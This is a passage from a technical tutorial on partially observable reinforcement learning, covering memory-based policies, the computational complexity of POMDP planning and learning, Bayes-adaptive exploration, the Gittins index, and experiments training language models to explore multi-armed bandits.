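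Optimal planning finds this schedule without any special rule for gathering information. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that inform the agent, since most do both. Running the machine earns money, but it also wears the machine and tests it. The Bellman equation over beliefs includes all of these effects, while QMDP leaves out the value of the test. I would therefore use QMDP where the agent gets good information whatever it does, but not where it has to act specifically to get that information.

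### Reacting to the latest observation

An agent can update its belief only if it knows the transition and observation probabilities. Learning agents usually don't know these, and in large problems the calculation is too slow anyway, so they need some other summary of the past.

The simplest agent has no memory and reacts only to the latest observation. Spaan describes a small example, due to Singh and others, in which this fails badly. The example has two actions and two states that look identical. In each state, one action moves the agent to the other state and gives a reward of 1, while the other action leaves it where it is and gives a reward of −1. The right action in one state is the wrong one in the other, so the agent should alternate between the two actions.

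A deterministic memoryless agent always does the same thing, because it always sees the same thing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its return is at best 1 − 9 = −8, which it gets by winning the first step and losing every later one. An agent that tosses a coin at every step has an expected return of 0. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate, which returns at least 8 even if its first move is wrong. An agent that could see the state would get 10.

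*Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning* (Barfuss and Mann, 2022) studies how agents learn in this example, using equations that describe learning averaged over many steps. A memoryless agent that explored enough took about 580 learning steps to settle on choosing at random, which gives an average reward of 0 per step. One that explored too little kept switching between the two fixed actions and averaged close to −1. When the agent could also remember its last action, it learned to alternate within two learning steps. In a small grid world, where the agent could sense only the walls to its east and west, one extra item of memory halved the gap in average reward between it and an agent that saw its exact position.

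Memoryless policies aren't always this bad. If the manager repairs the machine after every defect, her return is 67.7, closer to the optimal 69.8 than to the 61.4 from never repairing. If she instead repairs after each defect with probability 0.7, her return rises to 68.2. In an MDP, this kind of randomness never helps. Here it makes up for some of the missing memory, since one defect is often too little evidence for a repair and she can't remember whether there were earlier ones.

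### A window of recent observations

The agent could treat its last few observations as the state. Programs that play Atari games usually receive the last four frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving.

A short window works well if old observations soon stop mattering. Suppose one manager knows that the machine is good, another puts the probability of wear at 0.56, and both then see five good parts in a row. Their probabilities of wear become 0.28 and 0.37, so the difference shrinks from 0.56 to 0.09. A window that covers those five days loses little. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) describes research that uses this kind of forgetting to plan with a short history. But it also constructs a POMDP in which forgetting takes a number of steps proportional to the number of states, even though the observations are informative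 by a standard measure.

Sometimes an old observation stays relevant indefinitely. If a sign at the entrance of a maze shows which way to turn at the end, a four-step window will no longer include the sign when the agent reaches the end of a longer corridor. Lengthening the window helps, but each added step multiplies the number of possible windows the agent must handle.

### Learned memory

A *recurrent network* keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state $h_t$, and updates it at every step from the previous one and the new observation:

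$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t).$$

This has the same form as the belief update, but the agent learns $f$ from its rewards, so nobody has to supply the probabilities. The policy then uses $h_t$ in place of the state. A *transformer* keeps a long window of past observations instead of compressing them into $h_t$, and it learns which of them to use for each decision.

Neither network has to represent probabilities. Murphy notes that recurrent policies are often effective but typically don't plan actions to gather information, since they have no explicit measure of uncertainty. Information-gathering behaviour can still emerge when an agent trains on many related tasks.

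### How the substitutes compare

*RLBenchNet* (Smirnov and Gu, 2025) compared these options using the same learning algorithm, PPO, and networks of about the same size. When all velocities were hidden in *CartPole*, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, a window of four observations reached the maximum score, as did two standard recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU. This makes sense because two successive positions are enough to estimate a velocity. In *LunarLander*, also with velocities hidden, the window did well, but the recurrent networks stopped improving at a lower score.

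The results were very different in a maze task that requires long memory. The LSTM, the GRU and the network without memory did no better than acting at random. Two versions of a transformer learned the task, and so did Mamba-2, a newer kind of recurrent network, which came close to the maximum reward. But Mamba-2 struggled in *LunarLander*, so no network was best on every task. The LSTM and GRU had only one layer, and Smirnov and Gu did little tuning, so the failures may be due as much to the training set-up as to the networks.

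A recurrent network can outperform a memoryless one for reasons other than memory. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested simulated robots with some of their position or velocity readings hidden. In most of these tasks, a recurrent network with incomplete readings beat a memoryless network that received all of them. Memory can't explain this, because the memoryless network already had the information that the recurrent one was trying to reconstruct, so the type of network must have helped in some other way. Changing the width of the networks or the number of simulations running in parallel also made a large difference.

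They therefore suggest testing memory only on tasks where an agent with more information about the state does clearly better than one with less, all else being roughly equal. The gap between their scores shows how much memory could help. On a set of tasks that met this condition, with 30 training runs for each agent, two recurrent agents and a transformer all scored between those two. In the game *Battleship*, the upper limit was the average score of a policy that plans from calculated beliefs. Learned memory helped there but didn't match that policy.

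Transformers have been less dominant here than in language processing. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to their lack of a recurrent state and to the computation attention requires, which grows with the square of the sequence length. The paper also proves that a recurrent network with purely linear updates can track a fast-changing hidden state if the transitions are nearly deterministic. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) trains two networks together. Learning collapsed when both networks used a transformer or a state-space memory instead of a GRU, but worked reasonably well when only one did.

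An agent can sometimes remember what it needs without learning what to remember. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) left the recurrent part of the network at its random starting values and trained only the layers around it. In one task, the agent sees a single bit at the start and has to report it after a long delay. A trained GRU and a random one both succeeded every time at delays of up to 128 steps. For a linear recurrent network, the limits were 512 steps with training and 256 without.

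The random memories also did well on harder tasks:

| Tasks | Linear network: trained | Linear network: random | GRU: random, as a share of trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 small memory tasks | 0.458 | 0.464 | 89% |
| Robot control with position or velocity hidden | 832 | 792 | 92% |
| Four games seen as images | 0.624 | 0.694 | 95% |

A random recurrent network can retain information about past observations because it mixes each one into a hidden state of many numbers, where its traces fade only gradually. The trained layers then learn to extract what the task requires. When Wang and colleagues also froze the layers that directly follow each recurrent unit, the linear network's score on the 18 small tasks fell from 0.464 to 0.392.

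The GRU's success over 128 steps also suggests that storing information wasn't the main obstacle in Smirnov and Gu's maze, where the agent must navigate too. But random memory has limits. Wang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents with frozen recurrent networks failed at counting tasks. Counting requires the memory to add up evidence in a particular way, as the manager does when she decides whether a second defect justifies a repair.

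## How hard are planning and learning with a hidden state?

A computer can almost instantly find the best repair rule for one machine with two hidden conditions. In larger problems, finding the best rule can take too much computation even when every probability is known. Learning those probabilities is a separate difficulty, and it can take an impractically large number of episodes even in some problems where planning is trivial.

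### Too many histories, too many beliefs

Each day in the factory, one of three things happens: a repair, a run that ends with a good part, or a run that ends with a defective one. After 30 days there are $3^{30}$, or about 206 trillion, possible histories, and in principle each could require a different action. With $A$ actions and $O$ observations, the number of histories over $H$ steps grows like $(OA)^H$. Researchers call this exponential growth the *curse of history*.

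Many histories lead to almost the same belief, so a planner could use a grid of beliefs instead of histories. For two conditions, a grid in steps of 0.01 has 101 points. With ten levels of wear, each belief would be a list of ten probabilities, and the grid would have about 4.3 trillion points. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) gives the grid method's running time as roughly $(H/\varepsilon)^S$ for a plan within $\varepsilon$ of the best, up to a fixed power of $H$ inside the brackets. Planning over histories takes time exponential in the number of steps, while the grid method takes time exponential in the number of states.

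### Planning in the worst case

A cleverer method might avoid both problems. To show that none works in general, theorists compare planning with other problems, using three classes of yes-or-no questions:

- P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time.
- NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains those it can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes.

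Each class includes the one before it. A problem is *hard* for a class if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class.

The planning problem is to decide whether some policy has an expected return of at least a given number. By 1987, researchers knew that this problem is in P for an MDP, whether the return is a finite total, a discounted total or an average. That year, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is PSPACE-complete for a POMDP with a known model and a finite horizon. Dobson and colleagues note that the POMDP problem stays hard even if the probabilities are the same at every step and each state always produces the same observation.

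*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) outlines the proof, which turns a logic game into a POMDP. Two players take turns setting variables to true or false, and the first player wins if every condition on a list is true. A typical condition is "$x_1$ is true or $x_2$ is false". Deciding whether the first player can always win is PSPACE-complete. In the POMDP, the environment secretly picks one condition at random and makes the second player's moves by tossing coins. The agent makes the first player's moves and earns a reward if the secret condition is true. Since the agent doesn't know which condition was picked, it can be certain of the reward only if its moves satisfy all of them, however the coins land. A policy that always earns the reward is therefore a winning strategy for the game.

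Golowich and colleagues point out that the 1987 result rules out only extremely accurate planning. With 10 conditions and 20 coin tosses, a plan that fails for one condition and one sequence of tosses loses the reward only about once in ten million episodes. Later proofs showed that getting within a fixed distance of the best value is PSPACE-hard too. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* concludes that a designer has to choose between a performance guarantee and efficient computation, unless some of these classes turn out to be equal. For a discounted run with no end, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy reaches a given value. An approximate answer is still possible, because rewards far in the future contribute little to the value.

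Planning remains hard even when the policy is restricted. A memoryless policy is a small table with one action for each observation, yet finding the best such table is NP-hard. If any policy with a short description is allowed, the difficulty lies between NP and PSPACE, according to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*.

Planning is easier for an agent that receives no observations. Its plan is a single list of actions, which a computer can check quickly, so the problem is only NP-complete. An agent with observations can collect more reward, but its plan has to cover every sequence of observations it might receive.

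### What informative observations buy

In the logic game, the agent never sees anything that depends on the secret condition. Real sensors usually reveal something about the state, and Golowich and colleagues asked how much this helps. They call a POMDP *$\gamma$-observable* if, for any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

$$\sum_o \big|P_b(o) - P_{b'}(o)\big| \;\ge\; \gamma \sum_s \big|b(s) - b'(s)\big|,$$

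where $P_b(o)$ is the chance of observing $o$ if the state has distribution $b$. (This $\gamma$ isn't a discount factor.) Beliefs that differ a lot must therefore predict noticeably different observations. For the factory machine, $\gamma$ is 0.4, the difference between the defect rates of 0.5 and 0.1.

The value of $\gamma$ can be zero even if every state has its own pattern of observations. Suppose the machine had a third, half-worn condition with a defect rate of 0.3. A manager certain it is half-worn would expect the same defect rate as one who thinks it is equally likely to be good or worn, so $\gamma$ would be zero. Golowich and colleagues prove that planning can remain intractable when only the individual states are distinguishable.

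If $\gamma$ is well above zero, old observations soon stop mattering, so a policy that uses only a window of recent actions and observations is nearly optimal. The window has to grow only with the logarithm of $SH/\varepsilon$, which gives a planning time of

$$H\,(OA)^{C\log(SH/\varepsilon)/\gamma^4}$$

for some constant $C$. For fixed $\gamma$ this is *quasipolynomial*, roughly $n^{\log n}$ for a problem of size $n$. At $n$ = 1,000, with logarithms to base 2, that is about $10^{30}$, compared with about $10^{301}$ for $2^n$. The result requires no assumption about how actions change the state.

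These results describe growth rates, and their constants are enormous. With the constants in the proof of this bound, the window for the factory machine would be more than 40 trillion days long.

No algorithm can bring the time down to a polynomial if the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* is true. The hypothesis is that 3SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. It implies that for some POMDPs with constant $\gamma$, no planning algorithm is substantially faster than $n^{\log n}$, even for a fixed error of 0.1.

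### Decodability

In November 2026, Dobson and colleagues replaced observability with a weaker condition that is easier to check. A decoder uses only the latest observation to estimate the state, possibly with some randomness. A POMDP is *$\rho$-decodable* if some decoder outputs the true state with probability at least $\rho$, whichever state that is.

For the factory machine, the best decoder outputs "worn" after every defective part and, with probability 2/7, after a good part. If the machine is worn, the decoder is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/7 = 0.64. If the machine is good, it is right with probability 0.9 × 5/7, which is also 0.64. Always outputting "good" would be right more often just after a repair, but would have $\rho = 0$ because it is never right when the machine is worn.

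The chance that every guess is wrong for seven days is at most $0.36^7$, or less than one in a thousand. If the manager knew which guess was the latest correct one, she could ignore everything before it and calculate her belief from the actions and parts since then. She doesn't know which, but she can keep a probability for each of the last few days. The planner therefore needs only the recent record and a short list of rounded probabilities. Older history may still matter, but only through that list, so the method works even where a short window alone would miss history that still affects beliefs.

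The proof counts each guess as correct with probability only $\rho/2$, and it uses a window of

$$L = \left\lceil \frac{2}{\rho}\,\ln\frac{4H^2}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil$$

steps, or the whole episode if that is shorter. With rewards of at most 1 a day and an allowed loss of 1 in total, this is 48 days for an episode of a thousand days and 91 for an episode of a million. Planning time is again quasipolynomial for fixed $\rho$, and the same lower bound applies.

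It would be a terrible way to plan for this machine, because a 48-day window of actions, observations and guesses has about $10^{43}$ possible contents, whereas the grid of beliefs had 101 points. The theorem is useful when there are many states and $\rho$ stays well above $1/S$, the value a decoder can achieve by guessing blindly. For example, if every view a robot can get fits at most four places, picking one of the four at random gives $\rho = 1/4$, however large the building is.

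Observability implies decodability, with $\rho$ at least $\gamma^2/9$, but the converse is false. Linear programming finds the best decoder in polynomial time, whereas computing a sensor's exact $\gamma$ is NP-hard.

These results apply to near-optimal plans. Bovy and colleagues prove that *exact* planning is still PSPACE-hard when the agent sees the true state half the time, even though such a POMDP has $\rho \ge 0.5$. An exactly optimal plan must also act optimally in runs where the agent never sees the state. With 30 steps, only about one run in a billion is like this, so a near-optimal plan can ignore such runs.

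### The hidden combination lock

An agent that has to learn the probabilities faces a separate difficulty. The 20-step combination lock took at most 21 episodes when the agent could see how far it had got. In *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) describe a version in which a wrong action moves the lock into a bad state that looks the same as the good one, so the agent discovers the mistake only at the end.

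The agent needs about half a million episodes on average, as in the building with a million rooms. This number grows exponentially with the horizon, even with only two states at each step. Planning for this lock is trivial, because anyone who has the model knows the combination. In the logic game, planning is the hard part, and more data wouldn't help because the agent already has the full model.

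The lock is so hard to learn because its observations contain no information about the state. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition called *weakly revealing*, which is much like observability but measures differences by their squares:

$$\|\mathbb{O}x\|_2 \ge \alpha\,\|x\|_2 \quad\text{for every vector } x,$$

where $\mathbb{O}$ is the table of observation probabilities, with one column for each state. The factory machine has $\alpha \approx 0.37$.

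Their algorithm, OMLE, keeps every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one. In each episode it finds the model and policy with the highest predicted return, runs that policy and discards the models that no longer fit. The number of episodes it needs is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps, and in $1/\alpha$. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (2020) had already given an algorithm with a polynomial guarantee, but that algorithm works only if there are at least as many observations as states.

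OMLE can also handle more states than observations if several observations in a row reveal enough about the state. Suppose a light on the lock came on after every fifth correct action. The agent could then solve the lock in four blocks, each with $2^5$ combinations, and would need at most 128 episodes. If the light came on only at the end, it could again need about a million. The number of episodes grows exponentially with the length of a block, and Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this.

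These guarantees limit the number of episodes but not the computing time. OMLE has to plan across all the models it has not ruled out to choose its next policy, which is at least as hard as planning for one model. It is also unclear how many episodes are necessary. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) points out that most of the best bounds come from general-purpose algorithms.

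### Learning with hindsight

Sometimes the agent can learn the hidden states afterwards, for instance from a simulator's records. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that receive the hidden states after each training episode but have to act without them. This makes learning feasible even in POMDPs that would otherwise require exponentially many episodes. In the hidden lock, the agent could see from the record where it first went wrong, so 21 episodes would be enough again.

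Extra observations can also help, even if the learner never sees the states. *Sample-Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Multiple Observations In Hindsight* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lets the learner collect more observations after each episode from the states it visited. The states then only need to have different observation probabilities. The machine with a half-worn condition meets this requirement. If the factory kept each day's output, it could test a hundred parts from one day and usually tell a defect rate of 0.3 from 0.1 or 0.5. A mixture of good and worn days would then no longer look like a series of half-worn days.

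A good policy doesn't require the true model. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (Shaw, Manderson and colleagues, 2026) constructs two POMDPs that produce exactly the same observations under every sequence of actions but move between their hidden states differently, so a learner can't distinguish them from any amount of such data. The difference is harmless if the rewards depend only on what the agent observes, but it matters if someone later sets a goal in terms of the hidden states. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (Zhang, Amin and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a model that fits the data well must also have nearly the right probabilities, though its states may be labeled differently.

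### Several possible environments

An agent may have a short list of possible models without knowing which is correct. Bovy and colleagues study planning in this case when the probability of each model is unknown, so a policy is judged by its reward in the worst one. In general this problem is PSPACE-complete, so by this measure it is no harder than planning for a single POMDP. Their October 2026 results address the easier special cases.

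Planning stays NP-complete when the environment is blind, meaning the agent receives no observations, and also when both transitions and observations are deterministic. Picking one blind environment at random from a list gives a larger blind environment, so the list doesn't create an essentially new problem.

Planning can be hard even when the states are fully visible in each possible model. Suppose a gauge identifies the machine's condition exactly, but the manager doesn't know which reading stands for which condition. Each possible labelling gives an ordinary MDP that she could solve in polynomial time. Planning without knowing which labelling is correct is PSPACE-complete, because she can no longer identify the state from a reading.

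More memory can make planning easier. The best policy for the worst case usually has to randomise, and an agent without enough memory can't coordinate its random choices at different steps. For blind environments, planning drops to NP-complete once the agent has at least as many memory states as there are environments. It can then pick one of a few fixed action sequences at the start and remember which one it picked.

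### From worst cases to real systems

A hardness theorem for POMDPs means that no method is fast and accurate on all of them. It doesn't show whether a particular warehouse or robot problem is hard, or how common hard problems are. Liu and colleagues mention poker, StarCraft and some robotics tasks as hidden-state problems where learning systems have succeeded.

The positive theorems don't explain those successes either. In two-player Texas hold'em, before any betting, a player's two cards are compatible with 1,225 hands for the opponent, so no decoder can have $\rho$ above 1/1,225. The planning guarantee is useless at that value, yet programs play the game very well. Observability and decodability are sufficient for tractable planning, but poker must have some other structure that helps.

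I see the theorems mainly as a guide to what is worth changing in a system. Golowich and colleagues observe that designers often can't change how a system behaves but can improve its sensors. If the factory tested two parts a day instead of one, $\rho$ would rise from 0.64 to 0.76, and five days of guesses would be as likely to include a correct one as seven days are now.

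## Is not knowing the environment the same as not seeing the state?

A bandit is an MDP with one state, and an MDP is a POMDP with perfect observations. But an agent that sees the state of an MDP without knowing its transition and reward probabilities can treat those probabilities as part of a hidden state. Learning in the MDP then becomes planning in a POMDP, provided the agent starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each environment it might be in.

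This affects how one describes even a bandit. In *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs*, Powell objects to a tutorial's claim that bandit problems have no state variable. He argues that the agent's beliefs about the arms are its state, because the best choice depends on them and every pull changes them. The two views are compatible, because the factory's machines never change and so have only one state, while a manager who is learning about them moves through many states of knowledge.

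### Two rounds with an unknown arm

Suppose an agent has two pulls on a bandit with two arms. It knows that one arm gives an average reward of 0.5. The other gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The agent considers every value of that probability between 0 and 1 equally likely, so the arm's expected reward is also 0.5. An agent that looks only at the next reward has no reason to prefer either arm.

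But suppose it tries the unknown arm first. Half the time it succeeds, and Bayes' rule raises the arm's expected payment to 2/3, so the agent pulls it again. Otherwise the expected payment falls to 1/3, and the agent switches to the known arm. The expected total is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.083,$$

compared with 1.0 for pulling the known arm twice. If the known arm pays $p$, with $p$ between 1/2 and 2/3, trying the unknown arm first is worth $5/6 + p/2$ and staying with the known arm is worth $2p$. The unknown arm is the better first choice until $p$ reaches 5/9, or about 0.56. With three rounds the limit rises to about 0.59, because the agent has more time to use what it learns.

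UCB1 would explore here because it adds a margin of error to each estimated reward. This agent only maximises expected reward, without any such addition, and it explores because its plan takes into account how the first result will change the second choice.

### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

The same calculation works when actions also change the situation. A *Bayes-adaptive MDP* combines the visible state $s$ with the agent's knowledge $\phi$ into a single *hyper-state*. In the standard version, which *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes, $\phi$ is a table of counts. It records how often each action in each state has led to each next state, plus some starting counts that represent the prior. The Bellman equation becomes

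$$V^*(s,\phi) = \max_a\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\frac{\phi_{s,a,s'}}{\sum_{x}\phi_{s,a,x}}\,V^*(s',\phi')\Big],$$

where $\phi'$ is the same table with one more count for the transition the agent has just seen. Control engineers were already working on this problem in the early 1960s, under the name *dual control*.

Suppose the manager buys a second-hand machine that is worn. Its gauge works, but she doesn't know how quickly it wears. It is equally likely to be sturdy or flimsy. A sturdy machine has a 0.2 chance of wearing out on each day it runs in good condition, while a flimsy one always wears out after one day's running. The other numbers are as before, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

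A manager who plans with the average chance of wear, 0.6, never repairs the machine, because repairing is worthwhile only when this chance is below about 0.56. Her return is 40. If the machine is sturdy, she never discovers her mistake, because she can't learn how fast a good machine wears by watching one that stays worn.

The Bayes-adaptive plan is to repair the machine and see whether it lasts a day. If it is still good after a day's run, it must be sturdy, and she repairs it whenever it wears out from then on. If it wears out on the first day, the probability that it is sturdy falls from 1/2 to 1/6, which is just high enough to justify one more repair. If it wears out on the first day again, the probability falls to 1/26 and she gives up. This plan has an expected return of 48.6.

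A manager who knew which kind of machine she had would average 52.2. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022) notes that a Bayes-optimal policy tends to earn less than the best policy for the true environment, because it takes some actions to identify that environment. Here the difference is 3.6. According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), optimal exploration reduces only the uncertainty that matters for future returns, so the manager would never touch a dial that affected nothing.

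### The Gittins index

The computation needed to plan over beliefs grows quickly with the size of the problem. Suppose a bandit has ten arms with 0/1 rewards, and the agent may pull each up to 20 times. The record for one arm is a count of successes and failures, which has 231 possible values. The combined record for all ten arms has $231^{10}$, or about $4\times10^{23}$, possible values.

For discounted bandits with independent arms, John Gittins found a way to deal with each arm separately. The *Gittins index* of an arm is the sure payment per round that would make the agent indifferent between pulling the arm and taking the payment for ever. It can also be written as

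$$G(s) = \sup_{\tau\ge1}\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\big]},$$

where $s$ is the agent's knowledge of the arm and $\tau$ is any rule for when to stop pulling it. This is the best discounted reward per discounted round that the arm can offer. For the unknown arm with $\gamma = 0.9$, stopping after one pull gives 0.5. Stopping at the first failure gives 0.68, because the agent pulls more often when the arm is good. The best stopping rule gives about 0.70. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the index is about 0.87, so a patient agent would try this arm before one known to pay 0.85.

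By Gittins's theorem, always pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal. Richard Weber gave a short proof in which a casino charges a fee for each pull. An arm's fee starts at its index, where a player would just break even, and the casino lowers it whenever the player would otherwise quit. On these terms, no player's expected rewards can exceed her expected fees. A player who always chooses the arm with the highest fee breaks even, because she never leaves an arm while it is doing better than its fee requires. Each arm's fees only go down, and they don't depend on when she pulls the other arms. She therefore pays the largest fees first, so her expected rewards equal the highest possible discounted total of fees.

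The index can also beat a plan that looks only one step ahead. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives an example with boxes. The agent already has a prize of 10 and can keep only one prize. Opening either of two other boxes costs 1. The first contains 14 with probability 1/2, the second contains 18 with probability 1/5, and both are otherwise empty. Opening only the first box would gain 1 on average, and opening only the second would gain 0.6. But starting with the second box and opening the first only if the second is empty gives 11.4 on average after costs, against 11.3 for the reverse order. A box's index is the sure prize at which opening it would stop being worthwhile. The indices are 12 for the first box and 13 for the second, since $\tfrac12(14-12) = 1$ and $\tfrac15(18-13) = 1$, so the index correctly ranks the second box first.

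### Where the index fails

The proof fails if pulling one arm affects another. If the manager knew that two machines' pass rates added up to 1.1, every order on one machine would also be evidence about the other, so the two machines could not be valued separately.

*Multi-token Markov Game with Switching Costs* (2021) cites a proof that no index rule is optimal when changing arms has a cost, even a fixed one. When the number of rounds is limited, the deadline comes closer for every arm, including those the agent isn't pulling, so *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) treats the Gittins rule as only an approximation. If arms can change while the agent isn't pulling them, the problem is called a *restless bandit*, and *Multi-token Markov Game with Switching Costs* reports that finding even a rough approximation is PSPACE-hard in general.

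An index also fails if the agent can do more than one thing with an arm. Suppose the agent may take the first box without opening it, for an average prize of 7. If its other option is worth less than 2, it should take the box unopened and save the fee. If the other option is worth between 2 and 12, it should open the box first. The best choice for this box depends on the rest of the problem, so one number can't describe the box. Scully and Terenin note that this version is NP-hard. Indices run into the same problem in an ordinary MDP, because the agent has several actions in each state and every action can change which states it reaches next.

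### Planning for one guess at a time

Without an index, the agent has to plan over hyper-states. According to the survey, there can be up to $S^t$ of them after $t$ steps, because each step can increase any of $S$ counts. With 10 states and 20 steps, that is up to $10^{20}$. *A Comparative Tutorial of Bayesian Sequential Design and Reinforcement Learning* (Tec, Duan and Müller, 2022) describes the same obstacle in clinical trial design, where working backwards through every possible history is usually infeasible.

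Thompson sampling avoids this. Before each episode, the agent draws one environment from its beliefs and plans as if it were the true one, so it only has to solve ordinary MDPs.

However, Thompson sampling doesn't take into account what it might learn. In the two-round bandit, it starts with the unknown arm only half the time, and it sometimes explores in the last round, when information is useless. It earns 1.021 on average, which is better than 1.0 but well short of 1.083. Now suppose an engineer would tell the manager, for a fee of 2, whether her machine is sturdy. Paying would raise her expected return from 48.6 to 50.2. But a Thompson agent plans as if the environment it drew were the real one, so it never pays for information alone.

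In a simple bandit, the loss is limited. The survey cites a proof that, with two arms, Thompson sampling makes on average at most twice as many wrong pulls as the best possible rule, for any number of rounds.

### Visible in training, hidden at test time

So far the agent has kept learning as it acts, but many systems train on a limited set of situations and then face new ones. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that this turns a fully observable problem into a partially observable one.

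Their example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that always shows the right enclosure. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so using the map is optimal. In a new zoo, the map still shows the right enclosure, but the robot may misread it. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, although this was never the best choice in training.

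Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an *epistemic POMDP*. Each episode takes place in an environment drawn from those that fit the training data, and the agent doesn't find out which. If the prior is right, a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return at test time.

One test of the idea turns image classification into a game in which the agent guesses an image's label until it is right and loses a point for each mistake. For example, the agent might assign a probability of 0.8 to a picture being a shirt and 0.2 to it being a coat, and be allowed up to 100 guesses.

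- If it always guesses "shirt", it loses 20 points on average, because one time in five it is wrong 100 times in a row.
- If it can't remember its guesses, its best policy is to guess "shirt" two-thirds of the time and "coat" one-third, for an average loss of 0.8.
- If it can remember them, it tries "shirt" and then "coat", for an average loss of 0.2.

All three policies could look perfect on the training images, where the agent knows every label. DQN learned the first kind and repeated its wrong guesses on new images. Always choosing the most likely label would have been the right strategy in ordinary classification, where the agent gets one guess per image.

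For harder problems they proposed LEEP, which trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels and penalises each for disagreeing with a combination of all four. On four video games with 200 training levels each, it scored higher than PPO on new levels of three games and about the same on the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO's score on new levels fell below that of its untrained policy, while LEEP avoided the decline. Part of the gain came from using several policies, since four policies trained without the penalty also beat PPO. LEEP's policies have no memory either, so these results don't show how much an agent could gain by adapting during a test episode.

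### Training a policy to explore

An agent with memory can learn a good exploration strategy without calculating a belief. Tec and colleagues describe using each draw from the prior as a training episode. In the two-round bandit, a designer would draw a new success rate for the unknown arm in every episode and reward the agent for its total over both rounds. The policy with the highest average return is the Bayes-optimal plan, which tries the unknown arm and stays with it after a success.

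Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained language models this way on five-armed bandits. In each round, the model read each arm's pull count and average reward, reasoned in words and picked an arm. One version learned from the bandit's rewards, another earned rewards for matching a UCB algorithm's choices, and a third learned to copy written UCB calculations. Training episodes lasted 50 rounds, and the tests lasted 300.

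The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model on 64 test bandits. Multiplying the differences in average reward by 300 gives the extra regret compared with UCB, to within about 3.

| Agent | Average reward | Extra regret | Picked the best arm | Never picked it after round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 1.04 | 0 | 80.6% | 3 of 64 runs |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 12 | 78.5% | 0 |
| Greedy | 1.01 | 9 | 71.7% | 16 |
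| Model before training | 0.79 | 75 | 63.1% | 0 |
| Trained on the bandit's rewards | 1.01 | 9 | 79.8% | 3 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | −3 | 85.7% | 6 |
| Trained on UCB calculations | 1.05 | −3 | 81.3% | 4 |

Training removed most of the original model's extra regret, but Chen and colleagues found that it also made the models greedy too early. The model rewarded for matching UCB had the best average results of any agent, yet it abandoned the best arm in six runs, twice as many as UCB did.

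Six runs against three is weak evidence, but the model's written reasoning supports the finding. The model had settled on a formula in which an arm's margin of error depends only on how many times the arm has been pulled. In real UCB, the margin also grows with the total number of rounds. For an arm with two pulls, UCB's margin in this experiment rises from 0.70 at round 50 to 0.84 at round 300, so the agent eventually tries the arm again. In the model's formula, the margin stays at 0.37, so two unlucky pulls can rule out the arm for good.

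Short training episodes can't be the main reason for this. A Bayes-optimal agent does explore less when it has less time to benefit, but this model's reward in each round depended only on matching UCB in that round. Chen and colleagues point out that UCB mostly picks the arm with the best average later in an episode, so a model can match it most of the time by being greedy. The correct formula appeared early in training, but the model often got the arithmetic wrong and may have learned to avoid the formula because of those errors.

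Arithmetic also limited how well the skill transferred. A model trained to copy UCB calculations only for rewards of 0 and 1 made systematic mistakes when rewards could be negative. In one such test, it did not follow its own calculated ranking 78% of the time. A smaller, 3-billion-parameter model improved only a little when trained on the bandit's rewards but nearly matched UCB when trained to copy UCB's calculations.

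*Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian, 2026) extended training by imitation to MDPs and POMDPs. Fine-tuning roughly halved the gap to the optimal policy in MDPs with long horizons. At test time, though, the prompt included several runs of the optimal policy in the new task, so the model could copy good behaviour without having to explore to find it.

### Average case or worst case?

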